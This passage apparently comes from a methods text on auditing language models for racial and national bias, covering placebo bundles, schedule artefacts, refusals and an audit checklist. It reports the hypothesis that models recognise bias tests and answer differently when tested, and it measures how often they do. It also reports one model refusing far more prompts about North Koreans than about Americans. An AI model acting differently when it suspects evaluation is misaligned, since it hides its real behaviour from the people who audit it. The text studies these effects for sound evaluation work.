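A *placebo* keeps the form of a treatment but removes the ingredient that is supposed to matter. The bundles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood are placebos for the transparent audit, and they changed the interpretation of one of Lukk's most striking results.

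Lukk had also asked models to divide $10,000 among claimants. When the requests were identical except for names suggesting different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also differed in content, it did so 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models recognise the first version as a bias test and give the socially desirable answer, though he allows that equal treatment may simply be correct. Models rarely split the money equally when the requests differed only in the cause of the hardship, which supports the first explanation. But many people would accept losing a job through layoffs rather than drinking as a reason to give different amounts, while few would accept a name as one.

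A hobby is a fairer comparison because it is as irrelevant as race. Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave equal ranks within every bundle in which only race varied, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood varied, so the ties are not specific to race. The instruction allowed equal ranks and the applications were equal, so a tie does not show whether a model has a hidden preference.

The models may still have recognised the test, since bundles of otherwise identical applications look like an audit no matter what varies between them. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. They asked once with five possible answers, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and once as an open question. The table shows how often the models identified the request as a fairness or bias test.

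| Bundle | Five answers offered | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, race varies | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, hobby or neighbourhood varies | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised, race varies | 70% | 2% |
| Disguised placebo | 74% | 5% |

Models chose the answer identifying a racial comparison for 74% of placebos (last row), which contain no such comparison, so the list of answers evidently prompted most of these identifications. Without that control, the 70% would suggest that models usually recognise the disguised comparison. The 2% may be too low, because an unvalidated keyword rule scored the open replies.

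Placebos can also reveal when a statistic produces a gap without any bias. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs on identical input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial bias. However, six random draws from a normal distribution span 2.53 standard deviations on average and two differ by 1.13, so the ratio would be 2.25 even without bias. A placebo test with six arbitrary groups of names would have shown nearly the same spread. The simulations in Hung's preference study provided this kind of baseline for the instrument's share of the variance.

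### When the groups get different applications

The hiring audit showed an apparent bias against Black applicants only in its wording experiment. Under one paraphrase of the rating instruction, Black applicants scored 0.32 standard deviations below White applicants, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.22. A reader could easily have concluded that a harmless change of wording had exposed a hidden bias.

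The cause was the schedule, which assigned names to applications in a repeating pattern. To save money, the experiment used only 120 of the 480 combinations of application and name. The pattern's length shared a factor with the number of applications, so each application was paired with only some of the names. Similarly, if someone deals 12 applications to four groups in rotation and then starts again, every application goes to the same group each time because 12 is a multiple of 4.

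As a result, Black names ended up on weaker applications. The models had already rated these applications under the original instruction, which makes the comparison simple:

| Instruction | Applications given Black names | Applications given White names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 3.39 | −0.43 |
| Paraphrase | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 |

The racial gap was already present under the original wording. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, paraphrasing changed the gap by −0.01 standard deviations (−0.07 to 0.06). In a new run that gave every application an equal share of names from each group, the change was +0.01.

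This is a *composition artefact*, a difference that arises because the cells contain different items. The usual statistical controls for race, wording and model would not have removed it, because none of them accounts for application quality. The audit found it by checking whether the groups' applications had equal baseline ratings.

### Missing answers

A balanced schedule of questions can still produce an unbalanced set of answers. In an invented example, a bias test has 100 questions that give no evidence against anyone. Before safety training, a model names a person in 50 of them, and 20 of those answers fit a stereotype. After training, it names a person in only 20, and 15 fit the stereotype. Stereotyped answers have fallen from 20 to 15, but their share of the answers that name a person has risen from 40% to 75%. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language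 Model* (2026) dropped such a comparison because the training had changed which questions the model answered.

A model's bias may show in which prompts it refuses. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused any, rejecting 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Audits commonly discard refusals before scoring, which removes this disparity from the results.

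Putting the refusals back did not help. A polite refusal contains no biased words, so one of the word-list methods scored it as unbiased, and the group that the model refused more often appeared less mistreated. Language-model judges received one reply at a time, so they could not compare refusal rates. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside the bias score, with a separate category for replies that hedge before answering.

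Even a count of refusals can be wrong. In a second set of prompts, Llama wrote 20 of its refusals about North Koreans with a curly apostrophe in "can't", which the original filter did not recognise. Correcting the filter raised the ratio of refusal rates from 1.15 to 1.76.

Refusals can also depend on the rest of the interface. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Gemini refused 98% of short German questions about Swiss popular votes, but only 13% when the prompt gave the full context. If refusals were excluded, a comparison of average answers would set 2% of the questions against 87%.

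In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, 0.4% of replies were still unreadable after one retry. They report this rate only for the audit as a whole, although the effects at issue are equally small. At that rate, about 10 of the 2,400 hiring decisions would be missing. If all 10 would have been rejections of Black applicants, who account for 600 of the decisions, including them would move the gap by about 0.9 percentage points, given that about 56% of hiring decisions were favourable. The whole published interval is only 0.7 points wide. Such a concentration is unlikely, but a table of missing replies by cell would show whether it occurred.

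### Does the audit decide the verdict?

Vohra and Ravikiran's title is stronger than their results support. Their main evidence for it is that application order had the largest effect they measured. First-listed candidates gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest of 12 demographic effects was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference is 0.045, with an interval from −0.167 to 0.057, so the data do not establish that order mattered more than demographics. Part of the problem is that the largest of 12 noisy estimates tends to be too high, much like the spread of Morla and colleagues' six groups.

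The order of the applicants also could not have determined this audit's result, because each race appeared equally often in each position. In an audit that always listed the White applicant first, order alone could produce an apparent penalty of about 0.11 positions against everyone else, more than the 0.067 that started the dispute.

The other interface changes (rating, deciding, ranking, paraphrases and tool calls) did not alter the conclusion that no demographic difference survived correction. The audit's design had its clearest effect in the transparent bundles, where identical applications produced only ties.

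The original dispute remains open. When Vohra and Ravikiran repeated Lukk's study with their own models, Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than White claimants, and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher than White claimants. Both effects were in the same direction as in Lukk's study, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may be specific to charity requests, to Lukk's models, or to rankings that do not explicitly allow ties. The choice of model can matter. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on over 24,000 paired job postings each and found that an earlier bias towards White applicants had disappeared or reversed in every model from 2024 onwards.

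### A checklist for the next audit

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the ranking penalty for Asian names exists in lending. The tester should settle the following before sending any requests:

1. **The main test.** It should compare Asian with White applicants, since that is the disputed difference, and name the models it covers.
2. **The margin.** The published 0.067 positions is one choice. A smaller margin is better if a smaller penalty would matter to applicants.
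3. **The number of bundles.** For an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test when the true difference is zero, the standard error has to be about a third of the margin, or 0.023. The 750 hiring bundles gave 0.027. If lending rankings vary about as much, the tester needs 750 × (0.027/0.023)², or roughly 1,000 bundles.
4. **The schedule.** Every application should appear equally often with each group, in each position and under each wording. The tester can check this by giving each application a made-up quality score and confirming that the groups' averages are equal.
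5. **The placebos.** Some bundles should contain only White names in arbitrary groups, and go through the same analysis as the rest.
6. **The planted effects.** One should be a shift of 0.067 positions in a copy of the rankings. Another should come earlier, for example an instruction to favour one group, to check that the models respond to the names at all.
7. **The answer rules.** The tester should decide whether to allow ties, how many retries to make, and what counts as a refusal. If forced rankings might explain the dispute, the tester should run the audit both with and without ties.

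The published report should then include:

- the numbers of planned, completed and usable replies, with refusals, partial refusals and unreadable replies counted separately for each model, group and cell (*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports 3,720 planned calls, 3,712 completed and 3,711 usable);
- the results under another reasonable treatment of missing answers, as in *GYROval* (2026), which excludes them and then repeats the analysis with each question's most common answer filled in;
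- the average baseline rating of the applications that each group received;
- every planned comparison with its interval, marked as a difference, a confirmed null or unresolved;
- the placebo and planted results in the same units as the real ones;
- the prompts, the raw replies and the program that read them;
- a label on any data collected after the first look at the results, such as the 600 extra hiring bundles.
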